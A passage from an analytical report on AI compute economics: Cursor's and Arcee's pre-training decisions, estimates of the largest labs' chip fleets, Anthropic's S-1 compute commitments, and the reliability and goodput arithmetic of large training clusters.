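Composer 2.5 still used Kimi K2.5, but when Cursor introduced it, the company said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. In April, SpaceX had agreed to give Cursor access to its GPUs in a deal that included an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Cursor had dropped a planned funding round because of the deal. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, thought the companies suited each other because SpaceX's AI business had chips and talent but few customers, while Cursor had customers and a model but needed to control more of its supply chain.

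In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described the new model as a general one with 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. iFeng's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reported that the training goals were complete, while Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that pre-training was done but related training had only begun. Both could be true if post-training was still under way. On 8 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies were about to launch their first joint model.

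Cursor has helped pre-train a base model, but only jointly with SpaceXAI and on SpaceX's machines. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor (2026) then called Grok 4.6 an early look at what the companies could build together, but didn't say which base model it used or how they had divided the work. Developers had guessed that Cursor and Grok would start from the same base model and then do separate reinforcement learning, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

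The market's reaction to the purchase is hard to interpret. iFeng reported that SpaceX shares rose by as much as 17% that day. With the company worth about $2.66 trillion, a rise of that size adds nearly $400 billion, more than six times what it was paying for Cursor. Most of the rise must be due to something other than the value of Cursor's models.

### Arcee's cheap entry

Arcee AI, a small American company, decided to "stop treating pretraining like someone else's job", as it wrote in *Trinity Large*. The resulting model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee pre-trained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs. Arcee puts the total cost at $20 million for four models over six months, including compute, salaries, data and storage.

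The run took about 1.6 million GPU-hours. At the $2.50 to $4 an hour assumed earlier for GB200s, that is $4 million to $6.5 million, so the whole effort cost three to five times as much as the headline run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) also describes early attempts, not counted in the 33 days, in which the router that assigns tokens to experts became unstable. The team used two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, both as products and as a scaling ladder.

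They pre-train because large organisations often want to know where a model's data came from, which licence applies and which country's laws govern it, and want to run the model themselves. A company that adapts someone else's base model can meet only some of these demands. Cursor's embarrassment over Kimi suggests that some customers care about them.

Arcee's own figures suggest that the base model falls short of the company's "frontier-class" label. A lightly post-trained version beat Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from April 2025, on two of four standard tests and lost on the other two. By the formula used earlier, the run took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the estimate for MAI-Base-2. For $20 million, Arcee got a respectable open model and a team that has done such a run once, but it is still a long way from competing with OpenAI.

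### When a base model pays for itself

The financial case for pre-training depends mostly on how much a company would otherwise spend on a supplier's models:

Break-even spend = yearly cost of the programme ÷ (share of the spend replaced × saving per dollar replaced)

A final pre-training run might cost $50 million, which is within the range estimated for MAI-Base-2. If final runs are an eighth of research compute, roughly the proportion Denain and Wu found, the company spends $400 million a year on research compute. Staff might add another $200 million, for a total of $600 million. If the company replaces the model every year, the full $600 million counts as the cost of one year's use.

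Suppose the company can serve its own model for 40 cents where the supplier would charge a dollar for the same work. This is a guess based on Microsoft's advertised prices, which may not match its costs. The company then saves 60 cents on each dollar of supplier spending it replaces, so the break-even spend is $1 billion a year ($600 million ÷ 0.6).

| Case | Yearly programme | Share of spend replaced | Saving per dollar | Break-even spend |
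|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 scale | $600 million | All | 60 cents | $1.0 billion |
| Own model handles half the work | $600 million | Half | 60 cents | $2.0 billion |
| Supplier cuts its prices by 40% | $600 million | All | 33 cents | $1.8 billion |
| Arcee scale | $20 million | All | 60 cents | $33 million |
| Arcee scale, easy tasks only | $20 million | A fifth | 60 cents | $167 million |

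Research overhead matters most. Using the full range of $160 million to $600 million for Microsoft's research compute, with the same allowance for staff, gives a range of $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion for the first row. Failure also matters, because a company whose run fails pays for both the programme and the supplier in the same year. A one-in-five chance of failure raises the $1 billion to $1.25 billion.

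Microsoft sells AI through Office, GitHub, Windows and its cloud, so it is plausibly well above the break-even point. Cursor was probably close to it. Tunguz put Cursor's revenue at $2 billion a year in April 2026. If half of that had gone to model suppliers, Cursor would have just broken even on a programme of this size, without allowing for a failed run.

A company that could adapt an open model needs to compare pre-training with adapting, not with buying access. Cursor built Composer 2.5 without its own base model and charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth or less of GPT-5.5's prices. Compared with adapting, pre-training saves little on serving. It is worthwhile if open base models fall behind, if their developers stop publishing them, or if customers won't accept them. The run is then closer to insurance than a way to cut costs, and the break-even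 spend is of little use in deciding whether it is worth having.

### What each company was after

Microsoft's choice fits a company that wants lower costs and more bargaining power with its suppliers. Nadella's statement that "Outcome per dollar is the frontier" is consistent with that. Microsoft has trained three base models in little over a year, each on a more powerful cluster, which shows that the programme is more than a negotiating tactic but doesn't show whether the company intends to lead. It hasn't said how much of its customers' work its own models now handle. A finished product built on MAI-Base-2 will be the first real test of whether its models can match the best.

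Cursor did not pre-train at first because, by its own account, it lacked the chips, so that decision is almost no evidence of how ambitious it was. It moved to pre-training as soon as it had them. It is now impossible to know whether Cursor would have paid for a run of that size as an independent company, and any future run will reflect SpaceX's aims as much as its own.

Arcee pre-trained its own model because it sells model ownership. The run is good evidence that Arcee can train skillfully on a small budget, but it gives little reason to think the company intends to compete at the frontier. Arcee says, "We don't have infinite retries", and whether it can pay for a successor several times larger depends on customers and investors who have not yet had to decide whether to support one.

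## Measuring how much compute a lab commands

The largest AI labs probably each use the computing power of more than a million Nvidia H100 GPUs, but they almost never publish the number. Outsiders estimate it from electricity, spending and contracts, each of which can make a lab's computing power look much larger or smaller than it is.

### Chips, gigawatts and dollars

A plain count of chips is a poor measure because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

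The unit measures what chips could do at full speed, but a lab with 40% utilisation gets twice as much training out of the same total as one with 20%. The unit also understates how useful new chips are for serving customers, because that work depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

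Labs and cloud companies prefer to state their computing capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power their data centres can draw. The computing power a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts and a GB200 GPU 2.09, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. One gigawatt can therefore run 688,000 H100s, or 478,000 GB200 GPUs with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. With Amazon's Trainium2 chips, a gigawatt provides the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s.

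A gigawatt figure may cover only the computers or the whole building, including cooling. The building can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computers alone. OpenAI has said it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this covers only the computers, which implies about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it covers whole buildings, the total is little more than a million.

Estimating a lab's chip count from its spending requires a price per chip-hour and a spending rate for a particular date, because a yearly total gives only the average over the year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates that it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. That would pay for about 209,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 per hour each, 272,000 at $1.50, or 163,000 at $2.50.

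Spending overstates the compute of a lab that rents at short notice for high prices and understates that of a lab that uses cheap custom chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI but had about three quarters as much power capacity, according to OpenAI's estimate. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or that much of its growth may have come late in the year.

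### The five largest fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the latest comparison of the leading labs, covering all the compute each lab used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
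| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported because OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and then to 1.9. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

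Epoch AI says that Anthropic was "almost certainly" well behind OpenAI in 2025. The two intervals overlap, so the table alone doesn't justify that much confidence, though the spending figures also suggest that Anthropic was behind. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a figure that OpenAI, a competitor, produced for investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. It also checks the result against two Amazon sites that probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic rents many other chips as well, so a total above one million is plausible.

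Google DeepMind uses only part of the compute that Google owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and roughly three times what DeepMind used. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and systems such as recommendations use part of the rest. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but its lab shares them with the systems that choose advertisements and fill Instagram feeds.

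A parent company's chip fleet still matters as a reserve. Google could give DeepMind more chips next year if it thought that was worth more than renting them out, while OpenAI would have to find a supplier willing to sell.

Epoch AI also found that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38% of that. If the delay is two quarters, only 12 million were running and the labs' share is 51%. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The remaining compute goes to other language models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and scientific uses. While other users hold so much capacity, a lab with enough money can grow by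 outbidding them instead of waiting for new factories.

All these numbers are nearly a year old, and a lab's computing power can grow a lot in that time. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### What a larger fleet buys

A single pre-training run needs only a small part of a fleet like this. MAI-Base-2 used about 40,000 H100-equivalents for 38 days. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving, so by the end of the year it had perhaps 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, enough for more than twenty such runs at once. Final runs use a minority of research compute, so most of a bigger fleet goes to other things.

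The main advantage of having more compute is faster experiments. Suppose a lab has 40 ideas to test, and each test needs 5,000 H100-equivalents for ten days. A lab with 200,000 to spare can run all the tests at once and finish in ten days. A lab with 50,000 can run only ten at a time, so it needs 40 days. In that time, the larger lab could have finished three further rounds, each using what it learned from the one before. The advantage is smaller if the lab has few ideas worth testing, or if its researchers can't keep up with the results.

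More compute also allows larger reinforcement learning runs, which need more compute as the model grows and as training grades more attempts. A lab can spread this work over distant sites, as Cursor did, so its total fleet matters more than its largest cluster, which matters more for pre-training.

Finally, a lab needs chips to serve the models it has trained, and larger models need more compute per answer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry had too little compute to meet demand. A lab that runs short must limit customers' usage, raise prices or take chips away from research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. Usage limits interrupt this loop by reducing revenue.

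### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. It gave outsiders an unusually good look at a lab's compute. Anthropic amended the filing three times in November before its shares began trading on the 19th.

According to Anthropic's S-1, developing, training, improving and deploying models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly do the research that improves AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. On that plan, a lab uses compute for some of the work it would otherwise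 hire researchers to do, and there is no obvious point at which it has enough compute.

Anthropic's compute costs are hard to pin down, even with an official filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Forlini gives a total of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. If both reports are right, Anthropic spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter, more than in the second, even though it was growing extremely fast. Most likely, the $9.7 billion is the total and already includes the $2.4 billion.

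On either reading, research accounted for 75% to 80% of the spending. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the share was lower in 2025, at 60%, when Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving. So Anthropic kept most of its compute for research even while customers were complaining about limits.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-notice compute cost about 13% more than the same compute would have cost under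 those contracts, that premium alone would equal the loss.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated on 18 November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If OpenAI's spending triples steadily over the year, its third-quarter rate was about $55 billion a year, and at these growth rates Anthropic would catch up in a little over a year. But a lab that pays a premium for chips at short notice can catch up in spending before it catches up in compute.

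### Capacity promised

The S-1 also shows how much compute Anthropic has promised to buy. Mowshowitz put the purchase commitments in the October version at roughly $800 billion, Kahn at up to $750 billion and Forlini at $542 billion to $567 billion. Much of the difference comes from whether they counted leases. The total rose again in November.

| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276 billion |
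| All purchase commitments and leases, as of 10 November | $901 billion |
| The same, plus estimated compute payments outside the stated total | $1.05–1.08 trillion |
| Part of the $901 billion due by September 2027 | $71 billion |
| Part of the $901 billion falling before the end of 2030 | $452 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the $901 billion total and its timing. Its earlier article, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), adds the $150 billion to $175 billion of payments that the stated total excludes.

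About half of the money falls after 2030, so the headline total is a poor guide to Anthropic's position next year. The $71 billion due by September 2027 is more useful, and is nearly twice what Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. Even that sum depends on suppliers finishing their data centres, because Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the clouds deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The commitments are therefore strong evidence of how much compute Anthropic intends to have, but only moderate evidence of how much it will have.

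Anthropic also wants more control over its supply. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, it will lease computing equipment that partners install and run in data centres set up for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini reports that the reason given in the S-1 is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and could put their own needs first in a shortage.

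### Compute as a message to investors

OpenAI has cited its compute as a reason to invest in the company. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo that OpenAI sent investors in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI compared its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and said its own lead was "widening". It had identified more than 8 gigawatts for itself and planned to have 30 by 2030.

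Only the 1.9 gigawatts was in use. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, so getting from 1.9 to 30 would cost over $1 trillion. Other companies would have to raise most of that money.

The memo answered a criticism that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been making for months. In December 2025 he said that some players were "YOLO-ing" ("you only live once") and turning up the risk too far, which was widely taken to mean OpenAI. In February he said on a podcast that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Investors apparently agreed that spring, since Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had proved its discipline.

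Demand then rose sharply, taking Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said that this growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power. Kim had predicted that underestimating demand would cost Anthropic money, and the $5.0 billion of short-notice compute suggests that it did.

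OpenAI was right about how much compute the market would want, but wrong, or at least premature, about the value of its compute lead. You and Bye put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, well below Anthropic's. Part of the difference is accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its cut. Such sales made up 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from serving models in 2025. If that share still held, Anthropic's revenue without them would be about $50 billion, still more than OpenAI's. Anthropic had sold more with less compute, largely because programmers liked its models. The claim that OpenAI's lead was widening also looks doubtful now that Anthropic's spending is growing faster.

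Amodei warned about what happens if demand falls short, and that warning hasn't been tested because demand exceeded expectations. Strong demand doesn't show that the spending he criticised was prudent. But within a year of his accusing rivals of taking too much risk, his own company had signed commitments worth more than thirteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Each company had been praising the strategy it already had, so an investor could have discounted both messages.

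### Colossus changes hands

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II data centres in Memphis. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was taking all of Colossus, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus II.

One contract thus moved half of the compute SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025 to a competitor. Forlini reports that by October further deals had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, and that Google was also renting from SpaceX. The ranking in the table above could therefore change within months even if no one builds new capacity.

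Anthropic paid heavily to get compute quickly. Its rent of $15 billion a year would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if that paid for only the first site, and about $3.10 if it paid for everything both sites held at the end of 2025. Both prices are well above the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. The second site has been growing, so the actual price may be lower than these figures, but Epoch AI also suspected a large premium.

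Either side can end the May agreements with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion of the rent is committed at any time, despite the three-year term. Anthropic can leave if demand drops, but SpaceX can also take the chips back if it needs them for Grok, which would give Anthropic three months to replace them.

### The risk of fixed obligations

Anthropic buys compute years ahead and sells it by the token. Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who paid by usage. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract, just over 1% of what it has since promised to pay. The company says in its S-1 that it must grow quickly to meet its commitments.

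How quickly depends on how long Anthropic can draw on its savings. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion against $452 billion of commitments. Covering the $163 billion gap from savings would leave less than $50 billion for more than four years of salaries and everything else. If revenue fell by half, the gap would be over $300 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money unless it could borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate. Neither case looks likely at the moment because growth has been so fast, but Anthropic has little room for a few bad years.

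Other companies have taken on part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders put up $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres for Anthropic's use. For the chips, a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which gains from selling the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back and which is repaid last. Google supports the rent on the data centres in a similar way.

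Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, because investors would lend against a lab's promise to pay if an established supplier took on part of the risk. But this support makes the companies financially dependent on each other, in the kind of circular deal the Bank for International Settlements warned about.

Google, for example, is Anthropic's supplier, investor and customer, and also guarantees the rent on its buildings. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google would lose a customer, part of its investment and the rent it guaranteed at the same time. The chips that secure the loans would probably also sell for little in a slump bad enough to stop Anthropic from paying.

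Investors were still willing to take on the risk in November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its last filing before the sale, proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. A 17% gain implies an offer price of about $83, above the proposed range. One day of trading is thin evidence, but it suggests that the market's autumn fall had not cut Anthropic off from capital.

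Suppliers may be the weaker point. Much of the capacity that labs have promised to buy doesn't exist yet, and the companies building it rely on borrowed money. If lenders pull back, a lab could keep every promise and still not get its chips. A lab with most of its capacity already running, or with a parent that can pay for construction out of profits, is less exposed than one whose lead consists of contracts for 2028.

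## Keeping a large cluster productive

Training uses only a small part of the theoretical capacity of a lab's chips. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and held the other eight in reserve. The working GPUs ran at about 20% of their peak speed, and 90% of the run's time went to progress that was kept. Multiplying these figures shows that Microsoft got about 16% of the theoretical output of its installed chips.

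### How one fault stops a run

MAI-Base-1's 8,192 GPUs held 128 copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs. In every step, each copy computed an adjustment to the parameters from its own batch of text. The copies then averaged their adjustments, applied the result and began the next step together, a method called synchronous training. Microsoft AI processed 134 million tokens per step, and the main run took about 224,000 steps of roughly seven seconds each.

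No copy of the model can start the next step until all of them have finished, so one slow chip holds up the rest. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a run at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which chips slowed down one by one. Utilisation fell from 40% to 30% over about 11,500 steps and recovered only after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run.

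A chip that fails outright usually stops the run and destroys any work held only in its memory. Labs therefore save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's parameters and everything else needed to continue training. After a failure, the software swaps in a healthy machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Microsoft AI's software first quickly copies each checkpoint from the GPUs to ordinary memory, and a separate process then writes it to storage while training continues. Microsoft AI also made its training exactly reproducible, which slows it somewhat, so that it can check after a restart that the repeated steps give the same loss as before.

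Two metrics describe how well this works. Mean time between interruptions is usually given in GPU-hours so that engineers can compare clusters of different sizes. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time spent on training progress that isn't lost. Microsoft AI calculates it by dividing a run's ideal duration by its actual duration, so running slowly also lowers the figure.

MAI-Base-1's pre-training ran for about 21 days at 90% goodput, losing 51 hours. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from running below normal speed because of checkpoints, network problems, memory pressure and degraded hardware, which a count of crashes alone would have missed. The run also spent 14 hours not training at all and 6.5 hours repeating work.

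Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or six years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every half hour. Meta's Llama 3 training run supports the assumption. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) attributes more than 70% of that run's interruptions to hardware.

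### Meta's Prometheus

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an article on Meta's engineering blog, reports goodput above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder, Meta's new flagship model. The training runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, and later changes, including firmware fixes, raised that to more than 54,000.

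Per GPU, this is no better than Meta achieved with Llama 3 in 2024. But each newer GPU does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Meta now gets much more training done between interruptions.

Meta's Prometheus cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which relays The Register's reporting. At that rate, a single job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped about every 86 seconds. Over the following year, Meta cut the number to about 11 a day.

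Eleven interruptions a day works out to only 17,000 GPU-hours per interruption, so this count probably covers a different period or a wider range of jobs than the figure of 47,000 GPU-hours for Muse Wonder. Meta's target of two interruptions a day equals 96,000 GPU-hours per interruption, close to its other stated target of 100,000.

Much of the trouble came from the design of Nvidia's new racks, which connect 72 GPUs so closely that they work as one accelerator. The previous generation connected eight. ServerNews reports that with more than 600,000 of these connections, even a slight loss of signal quality forced the links to recover repeatedly, and one failed GPU could stop a whole rack. Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests racks before using them. Like Microsoft, it runs 64 GPUs in each rack and keeps eight as spares. A fault affects only one copy of the model, and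 the others repeat the interrupted step and continue.

The spares are expensive. With a million GPUs, Meta would hold about 111,000 in reserve. If its 85% goodput covers only the GPUs in use, as is usual, goodput across all installed GPUs is about 76%.

Repairs also take time to reach every machine. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026), an engineer's first-hand account, describes a firmware update that safety checks halted six days into its rollout across a fleet. Too many machines had restarted badly, but they were already stuck before the update reached them. The team corrected the check and finished nine days later. Vashishtha believes this update process now limits how much useful work a cluster delivers. The claim may be too general, since Microsoft's largest loss had several causes, but it helps explain why Meta needed a year.

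### The arithmetic of interruptions

Two formulas connect these numbers:

Time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption ÷ GPUs in the job

Goodput ≈ 1 − (time lost per interruption ÷ time between interruptions)

At one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs stops about every 28 minutes. If each stop loses 4 minutes, goodput is about 86%. For example, it could take 2 minutes to replace the machine and reload the model, and an average of 2 more to repeat lost work if the software saves a checkpoint every 4 minutes.

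| GPUs in one job | GPU-hours per interruption | Time between interruptions | Goodput, 1 minute lost | Goodput, 4 minutes lost | Goodput, 10 minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 47,000 | 5.9 hours | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 47,000 | 28 minutes | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 60 minutes | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 47,000 | 2.8 minutes | 65% | No progress | No progress |
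| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 83% | 33% | No progress |

A job on 8,000 GPUs can tolerate slow recovery from interruptions, but at 100,000 GPUs the speed of recovery determines whether a run is good or poor. A goodput figure therefore means little without the size of the job. If interruptions caused all of Meta's 15% loss, each one wasted about 7,000 GPU-hours. That is equivalent to stopping 100,000 GPUs for 4 minutes, which would be an excellent recovery time, or 8,000 GPUs for 53 minutes, which would be a mediocre one.

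The rows for a million GPUs look hopeless because the formula assumes that every fault stops the whole job. If a fault instead takes out one copy of the model on 1,000 GPUs for 20 minutes, a job on 100,000 GPUs loses only as much work as it would in a 12-second full stop. Keeping checkpoints in the GPUs' own memory also helps, because the software can save and reload them much faster there than in storage. Epoch AI calculates that this would allow runs on more than a million GPUs, and concludes that hardware failures won't limit the growth of training.

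### Testing small before training large

A run can also waste its chip time on a design that doesn't work well at full size. Scaling ladders exist to reduce that risk, and Microsoft AI's report shows how one works in practice:

1. Microsoft defines a family of models in which the number of layers determines nearly everything else.
2. It trains its current design at several sizes and fits a scaling law to the losses.
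3. It trains the proposed design at the same sizes, changing nothing else.
4. For each size, it uses the fitted curve to work out how much compute the current design would have needed to reach the same loss, and so the new design's efficiency gain.
5. If the gain holds up as the models grow, Microsoft adopts the change, and the new design becomes the baseline for the next test.

One such test asked whether to split every layer into experts, or only every other layer. Microsoft trained both designs at the four smallest sizes. Splitting every layer was slightly more efficient when measured in FLOP, with a gain of 1.03. Measured in training time, the figure was 0.82, a loss, because the design ran more slowly on Microsoft's chips, so Microsoft continued to split only every other layer.

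Testing on smaller models saves a lot of compute because the amount of training text shrinks along with the model, so compute falls with the square of the model's size. At 150 tokens per active parameter, training the four smallest models takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP in total, roughly one seven-hundredth of MAI-Base-1's main run. One test at full size would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train all four small models 130 times.

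Small tests can mislead, though. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft compared two mixtures of training data, one with about 50% code and one with much more science. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text. But when Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, the code-heavy model overtook the other halfway through training, even on science. Microsoft suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which helped small models but gave a large one little more to learn. Each of these larger runs used about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half as much as the main run for MAI-Base-1.

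### Marin's public prediction

Labs normally keep their forecasts private, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab knew how a run would turn out. Marin is an exception. Hall reports that the project's scaling laws predicted the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for the model with 16 billion active parameters, and the finished model did slightly better.

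The current run, with 535 billion total parameters, is a harder test. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of text prediction, from runs 300 times smaller. The team expected pre-training to finish on 1 December 2026. The final result seems not to have been published yet, so the only known evidence supporting the forecast is that the loss was on track two weeks in.

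The final score may not show whether the forecasting method works either. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. A score below the forecast would count against the method, but a higher score could come from those improvements.

Marin's run has also gone smoothly because it is small by frontier standards. Training 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 1,600 H100s three months at 20% utilisation. At Meta's rate of interruptions, the job would stop about every 29 hours. Hall says that the system recovers from hardware failures automatically and that the team hasn't needed to set up pagers for on-call engineers. That is impressive for a team of ten, but a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted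 about 60 times as often.

### One run across several sites

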